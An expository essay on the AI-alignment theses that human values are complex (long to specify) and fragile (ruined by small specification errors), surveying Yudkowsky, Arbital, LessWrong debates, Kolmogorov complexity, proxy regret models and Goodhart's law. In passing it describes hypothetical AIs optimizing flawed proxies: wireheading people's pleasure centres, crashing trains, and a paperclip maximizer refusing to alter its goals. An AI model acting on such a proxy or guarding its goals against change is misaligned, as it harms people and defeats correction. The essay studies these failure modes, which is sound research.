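# The Description Length of Values and Their Fragility Under Optimization

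## Two claims about human values: long to specify, and easily ruined by error

Complexity of value is the claim that human values take a great deal of information to state, so no short rule such as "maximize happiness" captures them. Fragility of value is the claim that a slightly wrong statement of human values can be nearly worthless once something powerful acts on it. Both claims come from writing about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, where they help explain why it might be hard to give a machine goals that people would be happy to see it pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did the most to develop them, and most later discussion starts from his versions.

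The two claims are usually made together. Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, describes the traditional argument that AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want) is hard because value is "complex" and "fragile". She explains this as meaning that the future we want is hard to write down, and that if we get it slightly wrong, most futures that fit our description will be worthless. The first claim is about how long the description is, and the second is about how much damage an error in it does. These are separate properties. A telephone directory is long, but a misprint in it affects only one person's calls, while even a short password fails if one character is wrong.

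### Bits, specifications, optimizers and proxies

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Ten bits can specify one of 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities, and each additional bit doubles that number. Specifying a ten-digit telephone number, one of ten billion possible strings, takes a little over 33 bits. A byte is eight bits.

Specifying a way to sort things can take far more information than specifying one of the things. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 65,536 bits, one for each pixel, so there are 2^65,536 such pictures. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* counts the ways to divide these pictures into positive and negative cases, and there are 2^(2^65,536) of them. A learner with no prior leaning towards some divisions over others would need to see a label on every possible picture before it could settle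 on one. Most divisions can't be described by any rule shorter than the full list of labels. Some can, such as "more than half the pixels are black", and the dispute over complexity of value is about where human values fall in this range of description lengths.

A value specification is any exact statement of which outcomes are better than which, whether in words, computer code or the weights of a neural network. Writers on AI often picture it as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky complains about people who offer him an incredibly simple utility function that is supposedly all a superintelligence needs. He partly blames himself, because he had once called an AI's criterion its "supergoal", which led some readers to look for one rule above all others. A value's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity or algorithmic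 complexity, is the number of bits in its shortest specification. That number depends on the language used and on what the reader already knows.

An optimizer is any process that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high on some ordering. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer, which steered the board towards positions it labelled as wins while Garry Kasparov pushed the other way. Natural selection is also an optimizer on this account, though it has no mind, because the DNA it produces ranks unusually high in fitness among all possible DNA strings. A stronger optimizer can reach higher-ranked outcomes, which make up a smaller share of all possible outcomes. For example, the best of a billion random candidates will usually be far more unusual than the best of ten.

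An optimizer may pursue an objective that differs from the value people intended, and such an objective is called a proxy. *Magical Categories* quotes a proposal to build machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to hard-wire the result as the innate values of more intelligent machines. A recognizer of happy faces is a proxy for happiness. Under weak optimization the proxy works well enough, because the easiest way to make someone smile is usually to please them. A strong optimizer can find other ways to produce smiles. Even "make people happy", which sounds much closer to the intended value, fails according to MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), because an AI with that final goal would turn people's pleasure centers up to maximum.

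### The essay that named fragility

The phrase "fragility of value" goes back to Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals and "metamorals" in reliable detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people criticize and revise their morals. Yudkowsky supports the thesis by imagining minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece.

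One of these minds lacks boredom, the human aversion to doing the same thing over and over. It works out the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another knows which feelings people most enjoy but lacks the idea that those feelings should refer to anything outside the mind. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky compares it to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives a person floating in a tank any experience they could want. His remaining case is the reverse, an agent that values everything humans value except subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not quite know whether such an agent is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

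He then writes, "Value isn't just complicated, it's fragile". Here he takes complexity as granted and adds fragility as a separate claim. He also limits the fragility claim, writing "Not every single blow will shatter all value". He asserts only that more than one possible blow would. If human value had a hundred components, and losing any one of five would leave the future without value, the essay's claim would be true. But an error that removed one component at random would still leave something of worth 95 times in 100.

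Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as components of human value, and claims that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. He calls making such a list a fool's errand. He adds that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few things, "we might even want to be friends". This is in slight tension with complexity of value, since it implies that a mind could differ from ours in most respects and still make a future worth having. The list still isn't short in bits, because each word on it stands for a lot of detail (boredom, for instance, shouldn't extend to breathing). But it does suggest that errors in a few components could ruin the future while many others could vary with little loss. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky similarly says he has no problem with a galactic civilization whose pleasures and life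 stories he could never understand. He objects only to a future in which nothing that values such things is left to bring them about.

Yudkowsky answers some objections in the essay. He doesn't think a superintelligence would notice that endless repetition is pointless and rewrite its goals. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives the reasoning for an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would judge any change to its goals by the number of paperclips that would result, and changing its goals would result in fewer. He also doesn't think boredom must be universal just because it evolved for a reason. He argues that most goal-directed minds would explore only as long as exploring helped them achieve their goals, and would then keep repeating the best option they had found. He considers the desire for novelty for its own sake peculiar to humans. He acknowledges that these answers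 are compressed, says the thesis needs about 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias as background, and leaves the full defense for another time.

The cases establish less than the thesis claims, because each removes a whole component of value rather than getting one slightly wrong. Leaving out consciousness may change only a few lines of a specification, but it is an enormous error in terms of what matters to people. A variant in MIRI's 2013 list comes closer to a small error, though the change is still large. It describes an alien species that shares almost all of human value but has a "much" lower "parameter setting" for boredom. The species might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colors.

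### Paired definitions

Much of this discussion has taken place on the online forum LessWrong, whose wiki page *Complexity of value* states both theses. Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules cannot sum them up. Fragility of value is the thesis that losing even a small part of our values could produce a future that most people today would find unacceptable. The page compares this to dialing nine out of ten digits of a friend's phone number, which does not connect you to a person who is 90% similar to your friend. MIRI's list includes the same comparison.

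The comparison with a telephone number illustrates fragility well, but it doesn't show that values are complex. A telephone number is only 33 bits long, yet one wrong digit is enough to miss the person you want. This is because telephone companies assign numbers without regard to whether people with neighboring numbers resemble each other. The comparison assumes that neighboring value specifications likewise lead to dissimilar futures, which is the point in dispute.

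To support the claim that human values are complex, the wiki quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake: life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure, good reputation and a couple of dozen more, ending in "etc." It argues that natural selection turned separate evolutionary pressures into separate psychological drives, so there is no reason to expect the items to reduce to one another. It also notes that the values that matter morally may be only a manageable subset of human values. None of this addresses what would happen if one of the items were missing.

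### Three propositions and 950 bytes

*Complexity of value*, a page on the now-defunct AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the most careful breakdown of complexity of value, dividing it into three sub-propositions. Yudkowsky and others last edited the page in April 2016.

*Intrinsic complexity* holds that value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. The page illustrates this with an imaginary programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe tiled with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After corrections, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, then a human living in a simulation. The programmer then has to explain that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds information that the earlier answers did not imply.

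*Incompressibility* holds that attempts to reduce human values to an elegant principle fail, including Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure, and that no simple instruction happens to produce high-value outcomes either. The argument relies on counting. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and the page's editors put the share that compress to 990 bytes at fewer than 1 in 1,024. The correct share is far smaller, about 1 in 2^80, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits and each short description can stand for only one string. But this count applies to strings drawn at random, whereas human values came from evolution and culture. The editors concede that no central demonstration refutes every proposed simplification. They claim a strong prior expectation that simplifications will fail, and its strength depends on how much a value system resembles a random string.

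The remaining sub-proposition, *fragility*, is that when an exact specification of worthwhile happiness is mutated, the value that the resulting AI creates "falls off rapidly". If the exact specification is 1,000 bytes long, an AI with 950 of those bytes may create 0% of the value rather than the 95% one might expect. The missing 50 bytes might, for example, have held the requirement that somebody be conscious to experience the good life.

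These figures are illustrative, not measured. The 1,000 is not essential, since a 20-byte specification that fails when one byte is missing would make the same point. The 50 bytes could just as easily encode something minor, such as people's preferences about the color of the sky. The wording is also stronger than in 2009. *Value is Fragile* says that some losses destroy everything, while the claim that value falls off rapidly as one mutates its specification seems to cover errors in general.

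### How the two claims ran together

Fragility is now treated as part of complexity. On the LessWrong wiki, "Fragility of value" redirects to the page for "Complexity of value". Arbital lists difficulties that follow from "complex / fragile values", including that they may be hard to learn from examples and that an AI that holds them needs some way to recover from mistakes. MIRI keeps two separate theses but offers a single remedy for "Complexity and Fragility", which is to have the AI work out what people would want on reflection instead of giving it a list of good ideas. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, from the same year, lists four core theses where MIRI lists five. It omits the fragility thesis but covers part of it under complexity, warning that telling an AI to "just make humans happy" will not suffice.

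Sometimes a single sentence makes both claims. The chapter *Value is complex and fragile* (2012) considers a wish to save one's mother from death, asking whether it would be enough for only her head to survive and whether a frozen head is a person. It allows that some finite set of statements could describe a person's judgments, but concludes, in a line from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human value system". Here "smaller" refers to length and "safe" to error. Yudkowsky has since added a note to his essay saying that it concerns the algorithmic complexity of human values, and that this matters for what an AI has to want, not for what it is able to understand.

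Arbital concludes that no simple hand-coded goal would achieve an adequate amount of value, whether "adequate" means 90% of the potential or only 20%. This conclusion needs both claims. If human value took very long to specify exactly but was not fragile, a short approximation might still be good enough. If it was fragile but short to specify, a careful programmer could write it down in full and check it.

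But the two premises each need their own support, even though they work together in the argument, and people have tended to treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. Frankena's list is evidence about length, while the mind without boredom is evidence about the harm an omission would do. We could prove that human values take a million bits to write down without learning how much damage one wrong bit would do. Nor would we learn the length of the full specification from a proof that a single omission would empty the future.

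## What it means for a value to need many bits

A claim about how many bits something takes is exact only once we fix a language. Andrei Kolmogorov, a Soviet mathematician, dealt with this in 1965 by treating programs as descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In symbols,

C_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x},

where x is the string, |p| is the length of a program p in bits, and U is the interpreter that runs the programs. A million zeros have a very short program, and so do the first million binary digits of pi. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results.

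For a value, the program has to take any two outcomes, written in some agreed notation, and return the better one.

### The choice of language

Changing the interpreter changes the lengths, but only by a limited amount. The invariance theorem states that some interpreters U are optimal, which means that for every other interpreter V there is a constant c such that C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + c for every string x. A general-purpose interpreter U can run a translator for V, so putting the translator in front of a V-program for x gives a U-program for x. The constant c is the length of the translator, which does not depend on x.

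In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) ask whether mathematicians could agree on one interpreter. They quote Kolmogorov, who doubted that anyone could choose one non-arbitrarily. He guessed that reasonable candidates would give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes.

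A language can be optimal and still give human values a description length of one bit. Suppose its one-bit program "0" prints a complete specification of human values, and every other program is a "1" followed by a program in some ordinary optimal language. Everything else gets at most one bit longer, so the new language is still optimal. The theorem alone therefore gives no lower bound on the description length of any single object. We also have to assume that nobody designed the language with the answer in mind, and we should trust only lengths well above the few hundred bits by which reasonable languages may differ. That difference would be several percent of a 1,000-byte specification (8,000 bits), but it could exceed the entire length of a 20-byte one (160 bits). It matters little for Arbital's informal version of the thesis, that Frankena's list of human values won't fit into one page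 of Python code, because a page of code is roughly 16,000 bits.

One short specification would be enough to show that a value is simple, but a program can certify that particular strings have high complexity only up to some fixed bound. Suppose a program could do this for arbitrarily high complexities. Then "find the first string that you can certify as needing more than a billion bits, and print it" would be a short description of that string, which contradicts the certificate. Bauwens and colleagues give the general result that every computable lower bound on complexity stops growing at some constant. So even if human values take many millions of bits, a proof of this is probably too much to hope for, and the case for their complexity has to rest on likelihood.

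### Counting short descriptions

Arbital argues from likelihood that most long strings have no short description, and counting programs makes the argument exact. There are 2^8,000 strings of 1,000 bytes. Compressing one to 990 bytes means finding a program of at most 7,920 bits that prints it. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^7,920 such programs, just under 2^7,921, and each prints at most one string. So at most 1 in 2^79 of the strings, or about 1 in 600 billion trillion, can be compressed that far. Arbital's figure of 1 in 1,024 is roughly right for saving ten bits, not ten bytes.

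This count holds in every language, since no language has more than 2^n programs of n bits. But it applies only to strings drawn at random, and most strings that people care about aren't. Ordinary software can compress an English novel to less than half its size, which would almost never happen if the letters were random. So we need to know whether values are incompressible like a typical series of coin flips, partly compressible like a novel, or highly compressible like the digits of pi, which a short program can generate.

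Arbital gives a reason to expect little compression by contrasting values with factual knowledge. Finding out what is true has a simple core, roughly "prefer simpler hypotheses" and "prefer hypotheses that match the evidence". Natural selection shaped human brains to answer questions such as where the fruit trees are, and that core let the same brains later work out general relativity. Arbital claims that what is good has no such core. If so, an AI that behaves well on a varied set of moral problems may still fail on one unlike them. The lack of a core would explain why values don't compress, but it is nearly the same claim.

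Whether one finds it plausible that value is complex depends partly on what one thinks values are. In the comments on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a 2010 LessWrong post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, a philosopher pointed out that if value depends on the characteristics of human beings, it can inherit their complexity. But if there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks (moral realism), the usual preference for simple theories applies to them too, and we should expect value to be simple. He thought LessWrong was far too confident that value is complex and depends on human characteristics. In the survey he cited, 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. Another commenter found that the gap was much smaller among philosophers who worked on the question, 42.5% to 38.2%. Arbital accepts that nobody can establish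 its thesis definitively without first settling on an account of what makes things valuable.

Past attempts to find a simple description of human value have failed. Besides Bentham's, Arbital cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to progress in compressing what one senses. These failures are some evidence that human value needs many bits, but Dai made a good point about how weak that evidence is. Utility functions short enough for people to write by hand are a tiny share of all utility functions, but there are still an enormous number of them. There are about 2^8,001 programs of up to 1,000 bytes, while philosophers have tried perhaps a few hundred ideas, most of them never written as programs.

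### Four different lengths

Even for a fixed description language, people have used "complexity of value" to mean at least four different lengths, and a value that is long by one measure can be short by another.

An exact specification of a person's values gets every comparison between outcomes right, but some of its length may not matter to anyone. Suppose a person cares about 30 things and weighs them against each other at fixed rates. Writing each rate to 50 binary digits takes 1,500 bits, and an exact statement takes infinitely many if the digits go on forever without a pattern. Using five binary digits per rate takes only 150 bits and gives the rates to within a few percent.

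A specification is adequate if optimizing for it secures some stated share of the achievable value. The shortest adequate specification can't be longer than the exact one, which is itself adequate, and it may be far shorter. How much shorter depends on how many outcomes are acceptable, and this relationship can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. Arbital's formal truth condition concerns the length of the shortest adequate specification. It counts complexity of value as true if there is no reliably knowable way to specify an AI's preferences briefly such that running the AI achieves "enough" of the possible value. Proving that the exact specification is long therefore wouldn't establish Arbital's thesis.

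An indirect specification describes how to find the value instead of stating it. For example, it could direct an AI to study human brains and do what their owners would want on reflection. The specification then needs only the rule for extracting the value, because the rest of the information is in people's brains. Arbital's definition excludes such "meta" solutions, and Arbital also notes that nobody yet knows a simple rule that takes in observations of humans and returns their true values. Kolmogorov complexity does not exclude them, because it measures the length of the shortest program, however indirect the program's method.

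Arbital's own example shows how large the difference could be. It describes a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with about 100 states that reruns entire evolutionary histories, creating a hundred billion intelligent species in order to pick out one that resembles humanity. A two-symbol machine with that many states takes only about 1,700 bits to specify, or a little over 200 bytes, and another 37 bits are enough to identify one species among a hundred billion. If such a machine exists, then human values are simple in Kolmogorov's sense, and Arbital's 1,000 bytes was an overestimate. Arbital rules the machine out because it would use an absurd amount of computing power, and because making and discarding all those thinking beings would be monstrous. These are good reasons not to build it, but they limit the thesis to specifications that people could run and would be willing to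 run, which is a narrower claim than the one about Kolmogorov complexity.

Conditional description length is the number of bits needed to specify something when other information is already given. Kolmogorov defined it too, as C_U(x|y) = min{|p| : U(p, y) = x}, where the program p can read y as it runs. *War and Peace* takes millions of bits to write out, but only about 20 bits to identify for someone who has it in a numbered library of a million books. For an AI, the given information would be its model of the world. Arbital says that writing a rule for worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing one that recognizes pictures of cats, which it calls impossible. Yet a program that already sorts pictures into 1,000 categories needs only ten more bits to single out the cats. Language models have learned a great deal about what people value, so conditional length may now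 matter most in practice. It is short only if the model already contains the right concept, and someone still has to select that concept over similar ones.

These lengths can differ enormously. Human values could take billions of bits to state exactly, a few thousand to state adequately, two thousand to specify by rerunning evolution, and fifty to specify given a good enough model of people. Nobody knows the real figures. The claim that value is complex could refer to any of these lengths, and it matters which one is meant. Frankena's list is evidence about the exact specification, but a programmer who wants to build a safe machine needs to know about the others.

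### Deep Blue's 8,000 terms

The length also depends on which things a mind values for their own sake and which it values only as means. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* pointed out that Deep Blue's utility function, the formula it used to score chess positions, had 8,000 parts and contained a lot of information. But if you threw it all away and knew only that the aim was to win at chess, you could still build a machine that played just as well, though the details would differ. The commenter thought human values were also implementation details that we mistake for the real target.

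Another commenter replied by imagining a Deep Blue with emotions. If it took joy and meaning from the 8,000 parts themselves, whether or not it won, losing them would be a disaster for it. It would have no reason to care that its programmers had wanted a machine that won at chess.

The two commenters agree about the machine but disagree about which case humans resemble. If only winning counts, a specification needs the rules of chess and a preference for checkmate, which fit in a page or two of code. If each of the 8,000 parts counts for its own sake, the specification has to list them all with their weights, which takes 80,000 bits at only ten bits per part.

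One test, from Arbital, of the claim that people want A only for the sake of B is to look for a more effective way of getting B. A little more freedom makes people a little happier, so a weak happiness optimizer might well grant it. A powerful one would make a large number of brains and set them to maximum happiness, and nobody in that future would be free. If you object to this, you don't want freedom merely as a means to happiness. The real Deep Blue would sacrifice its queen, which its scoring formula rated highly, whenever its search found a forced win. Natural selection shaped human drives by how many descendants they left, but people who learn this don't start treating love and friendship as crude methods for having grandchildren, and many of them go on using contraception. So I think the second commenter has the stronger argument about evolution's "target", but our many drives could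 still serve some simpler thing that we do care about.

Deep Blue needed the 8,000 parts of its evaluation function because it couldn't search to the end of the game. With unlimited computing power, it could have played perfectly using only the rules of chess and the aim of winning. Some of the apparent description length of human values could have the same cause, if we use many rules of thumb to approximate something we can't calculate.

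### Complex values and simple futures

The length of a value is also different from the complexity of the world it would produce, though people confuse the two. In a 2010 post, Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium" (matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible), which it ranks orders of magnitude above everything else. While the alien can't fulfill this desire, it behaves much like a typical human. If it hands its values to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up full of orgasmium, which is simple and uniform, even though the alien's values take more bits to state than ours.

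Dai suspected that something similar could be true of people. We have many desires that don't reduce to each other, but most of them don't scale with resources. A galaxy is not much better than a planet for someone who wants good food and the respect of their neighbors. If only a few human values keep growing with the resources available, those few will mostly determine what a rich future looks like, and an AI that held only those might obtain almost everything we want. Suppose 100 desires are each worth one unit once satisfied, and one more desire can yield ten billion units from a galaxy's resources. An AI that left out the 100 would lose about one part in a hundred million of the total value. The shortest adequate specification of our values could then be much shorter than the exact one.

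*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* acknowledges that this works only if the values are added together. If the desires that don't scale multiply the ones that do, then leaving one out could be ruinous. Dai didn't claim to know which of our values scale. He also worried that people would use the idea as an excuse to keep believing in their one great moral principle.

The comments supplied a bound in the other direction. If the set of possible outcomes is finite, a program can go through all of them and print the one that scores highest. So, apart from a small overhead for joining the pieces together,

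C(best outcome) ≤ C(utility function) + C(set of options).

A simple utility function over a simply described set of options always has a best outcome that is simple in Kolmogorov's sense, meaning that it has a short description, even if it looks intricate. One commenter objected that filling the universe with orgasmium would take interstellar travel, nuclear fusion and victories over other civilizations, none of which sounds simple. His opponent replied that the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, also looks complicated but comes from a very short formula. The commenter then observed that "find a root of sin(x)" is a simple problem with many complicated solutions, since most of its infinitely many roots are huge multiples of pi. His opponent then narrowed the claim to say that no simple problem has only complicated solutions.

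The bound is correct, but it is less informative about real futures than it seems. An AI's options depend on the actual arrangement of the stars and of everyone already alive, and describing that arrangement could take far more bits than describing any utility function. So a future could contain an enormous amount of information even if the goal behind it was a single line of code. We therefore can't infer the length of a value's specification from the richness of the resulting world, or assume that a long specification will produce a rich world.

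### What a messy origin could show

The most common argument that human values take many bits to describe is that natural selection gave us separate drives. This origin also implies an upper limit. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, so the part of our values that we inherit through our genes can't take more bits than that to describe, given the physics and the environment in which the genes act. Culture may add more. The genetic limit is high enough to allow values that no programmer could write by hand.

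In 2011 Dai asked what the argument shows about people's actual values. Evolution explains why our drives and habits are complicated. But if our actual values are the ones we would endorse in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting our intuitions and principles until they no longer conflict, then much of that complexity might be mere behavior that we would discard after enough thought. When another commenter asked whether he would really give up boredom, Dai said it seemed plausible that he might. He sometimes wished he got bored less easily. His dislike of a future of endless repetition seemed to come from a dislike of things that are too easy, which might in turn come from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base a value on that. He also thought that intuitions don't start out as preferences, so we need reasons to turn one into a preference, not reasons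 to reject it.

Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the forum, replied that it is simplicity that needs evidence, because only a few of all possible values are simple. For humans to have one of those few, our brains would need a clean design governed by that goal, but they have "a lot of accidental complexity in every joint". He compared expecting a simple summary of this complexity to expecting the air molecules in a room to gather in one corner on a regular grid. Dai asked why all the complexity should be relevant. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random without valuing it, and how easily a person gets addicted to gambling isn't obviously part of what they want.

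Nesov applies the counting argument to brains instead of strings, but his comparison to molecules in a room can be used against him. Recording the molecules' exact positions would take an enormous number of bits, yet a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, are enough for almost anything we want to know about the air. The molecules are indeed extremely unlikely to form a grid in the corner, but the short summary is still available. Dai was asking whether human values have such a summary, and the disorder of the details doesn't answer that question.

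Nesov also replied, more practically, that even if our values are simple, we don't know what they are. All we can give an AI is our uncertain knowledge of them, which is complicated. Dai answered that whether our values are simple still matters for planning. If they might be simple, someone might discover them within a few decades and program them in directly, but if we know they're complex, we can rule out that plan now.

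Some commenters thought that values would keep most of their description length after reflection. One argued that people would want to keep many of their values. Someone who wants varied experiences, or wants to protect the people they love, will usually also want to go on wanting these things. He added that even supposedly simple moral theories are long when stated exactly. A utilitarian has to say what counts as a pleasure, whether storing a bigger number in a computer's memory makes a being ten times as valuable, whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether to maximize total or average welfare, and how to compare infinite worlds. Changing any of these answers can dramatically change what the theory recommends, and he thought utilitarians had made little progress in 60 years towards a theory precise enough to program. Dai accepted that this might be enough to show that we're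 unlikely to get values right by writing them down. But by the same reasoning, a pleasure maximizer's values would be complex too, so this gives no special support to the argument from evolution.

Others doubted that reflection has a single result. A person who starts by protecting their values against simplification could end up with quite different values from a person who starts by weeding them out, without either making a mistake. The description of human values could then be long for one person and short for another. Dai concluded that people who believe in complex values might have to fall back on the weaker claim that the plans of someone with simple values are bad by other people's standards.

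Muehlhauser and Helm, two MIRI researchers, make the case without relying on origins. They use thought experiments in moral philosophy and research on motivation, moral judgment and the neuroscience of choice to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. This evidence is better because it concerns the minds we have now rather than the process that made them. But we still can't infer from research on how people choose today which of their drives they would keep after long reflection.

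A value's messy origin is at most evidence that the value needs a long specification, and only to the extent that people would keep the mess after thinking it over. It isn't evidence of how much harm would come from leaving the value out of an AI's objective. A taste for salt and a sense of fairness may both be accidents of our ancestors' lives, with equally untidy histories in the genome, yet leaving out fairness might do great harm and leaving out the taste for salt almost none.

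## What it means for a value to be fragile under optimization

How much harm an error does depends on the value, the error, and how hard something optimizes for the mistaken specification. For example, a value might depend on a single number x between 0 and 1 and be highest at a target t. An optimizer that is given the slightly wrong target t + e, and is strong enough to hit it exactly, will set x to t + e.

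Suppose x is worth −(x − t)², where t is the true target. Optimizing for a target that is off by e then loses e² in value, however many digits t has. Even if t takes a million digits to write out, a specification that keeps only the first three decimal places is off by less than 0.001, so the loss is less than 0.000001.

Suppose instead that x is worth 1 within a radius r of the target and 0 everywhere else. If r is 0.001, the error of 0.01 that was almost harmless before now destroys all the value. The drop would be just as sudden if the target were exactly one half, which takes only a few bits to state.

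Regret is the true value lost by optimizing a proxy. If f is the true value and g is the proxy, regret is the highest available f minus the f of the outcome that optimizing g produces.

### Outcome width and error tolerance

An outcome is acceptable if its true value reaches a stated threshold. Outcome width is the share of possible outcomes that are acceptable, under a stated way of weighting them. Error tolerance is the largest error a specification can contain and still give an acceptable outcome when optimized. Width depends only on the value, the threshold and the weighting, while tolerance also depends on the optimizer and on how we measure the error.

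With a single number and a radius r, the width is 2r and the tolerance is r, so they are almost the same. They can differ greatly when there are more numbers to get right. Suppose a good outcome requires 100 settings, each between 0 and 1, to be within 0.1 of their targets. At most one outcome in about 10^70 is acceptable, since 0.2^100 is roughly 10^−70. But a specification can be wrong by 0.1 in every setting at once and still lead to an acceptable outcome. Each extra setting divides the width by at least five but doesn't change the tolerance. So even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, it doesn't follow that a slightly wrong specification leads to a worthless one.

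A value can also have a large outcome width but a low error tolerance. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains arrive. People rate letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The agent's ratings are the same, except that it rates the crash at 1.0. If every outcome without a crash is acceptable, the outcome width is 75%, yet this one wrong rating is enough to make a strong optimizer crash the trains. In a junction with 1,000 states and only one possible crash, the width would be 99.9%, and one wrong rating could still cause the crash.

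For worlds with finitely many states, Cross and colleagues measure a proxy's error as the share of states it rates wrongly. They call a proxy catastrophic if every optimizer that pursues it ends up, as its power grows, at the worst outcome by human standards. They prove that if people rate no state as perfect (a score of 1), a single wrong rating can produce a catastrophic proxy. If people do rate some states as perfect, and use at least three different scores overall, the number of wrong ratings needed is one more than the number of perfect states. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, a catastrophic proxy needs 101 wrong ratings. Because 1 is the highest score allowed, any perfect state that keeps its score at least ties for the highest, so all 100 must be rated lower and the worst state must be rated higher.

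Here a larger share of excellent outcomes does allow more wrong ratings before a catastrophe, but a small change in scores can remove that tolerance. If people scored those 100 states at 0.999 instead, one wrong rating would again be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even with 100 perfect states, a single wrong rating can tie the worst state with the best ones. The definition doesn't count this tie as a catastrophe, because some optimizers would break it well, but relying on that would be risky.

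### Regret as optimization gets stronger

Real optimizers don't hit their targets exactly, so regret also depends on optimization strength. Cross and colleagues describe an optimizer as a rule that starts from some probability distribution over states and shifts probability towards states that score high on g. The larger its power k, the more it shifts. A Boltzmann optimizer, for instance, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k·g) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Regret is then

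Regret(g, k) = max f − E[f after optimizing g with power k],

where E stands for the average over the resulting distribution. Applying the Boltzmann rule to the railway example, with all four states equally likely at the start, gives these average true values:

| Power k | Agent with the correct ratings | Agent with one wrong rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

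The best state is worth 0.9, so at power 50 the regret is practically zero with the correct ratings and 0.89 with one wrong rating. At power zero the ratings make no difference, so the regret of 0.40 in that row comes from weak optimization rather than error. A value is fragile if regret rises steeply as the error grows from zero under strong optimization. High regret under weak optimization isn't a sign of fragility.

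The wrong rating does harm from the start in this example because the crash is one of only four states. Often a flawed proxy helps at first. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses the term proxy failure for cases where maximizing the proxy eventually lowers true utility. The value with a sharp edge behaves this way. Suppose r is 0.01, the specified target is off by 0.02, and the optimizer draws n random numbers and keeps the one closest to the wrong target. The chance of an acceptable outcome is 2% with one draw, about 20% with 25 draws, 7% with 100 draws and practically zero with 1,000. With the correct target, 100 draws would succeed 87% of the time. The weaker searches sometimes succeed because their closest draw is far enough from the wrong target to fall within r of the correct one.

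### Slightly different values and extreme optimization

Under the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 definition, value is fragile if very intense optimization for one agent's values would, by default, produce a future worth little to another agent whose values are only slightly different. He means both agents' values "on reflection", the ones they would endorse after thinking them over.

He then offers a revised version that drops the reflection and compares any two value systems that differ at least slightly. An AI that optimizes very hard for paperclips makes a future that people would find worthless, even if more thought would have led the AI to prefer staples. The drawback is that values nobody has thought through may contradict each other, which would make it unclear what optimizing for them means.

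Carlsmith separates fragility from what he calls extremely non-convergent reflection, the claim that two agents with slightly different psychologies would end up with at least somewhat different values after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. People with very different starting points might all converge on the same values, even if a small departure from those values would be disastrous under strong optimization. In that case, an AI could start from a rough copy of human psychology and reach those same values through reflection. Or people's values might differ a little after reflection, but each person might be quite happy in a future optimized for someone else's values. You should expect to dislike your neighbor's ideal future only if both claims are true.

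Carlsmith also asks whether the optimization has to be extreme. He thinks that some extremity matters to the argument, but he leaves open how much is necessary for which differences in values. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. Under mild optimization, it would mostly do what an AI with the right concepts would do, and it would take more extreme optimization to make their behavior diverge. A desire for paperclips differs greatly from human values, so even a mild effort to make paperclips produces very little that people want.

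Research on Goodhart's law gives a partial answer. The law says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy measure as the true goal plus a random error, and selects the options that score highest on it. In this model, the effect of selecting more strictly depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

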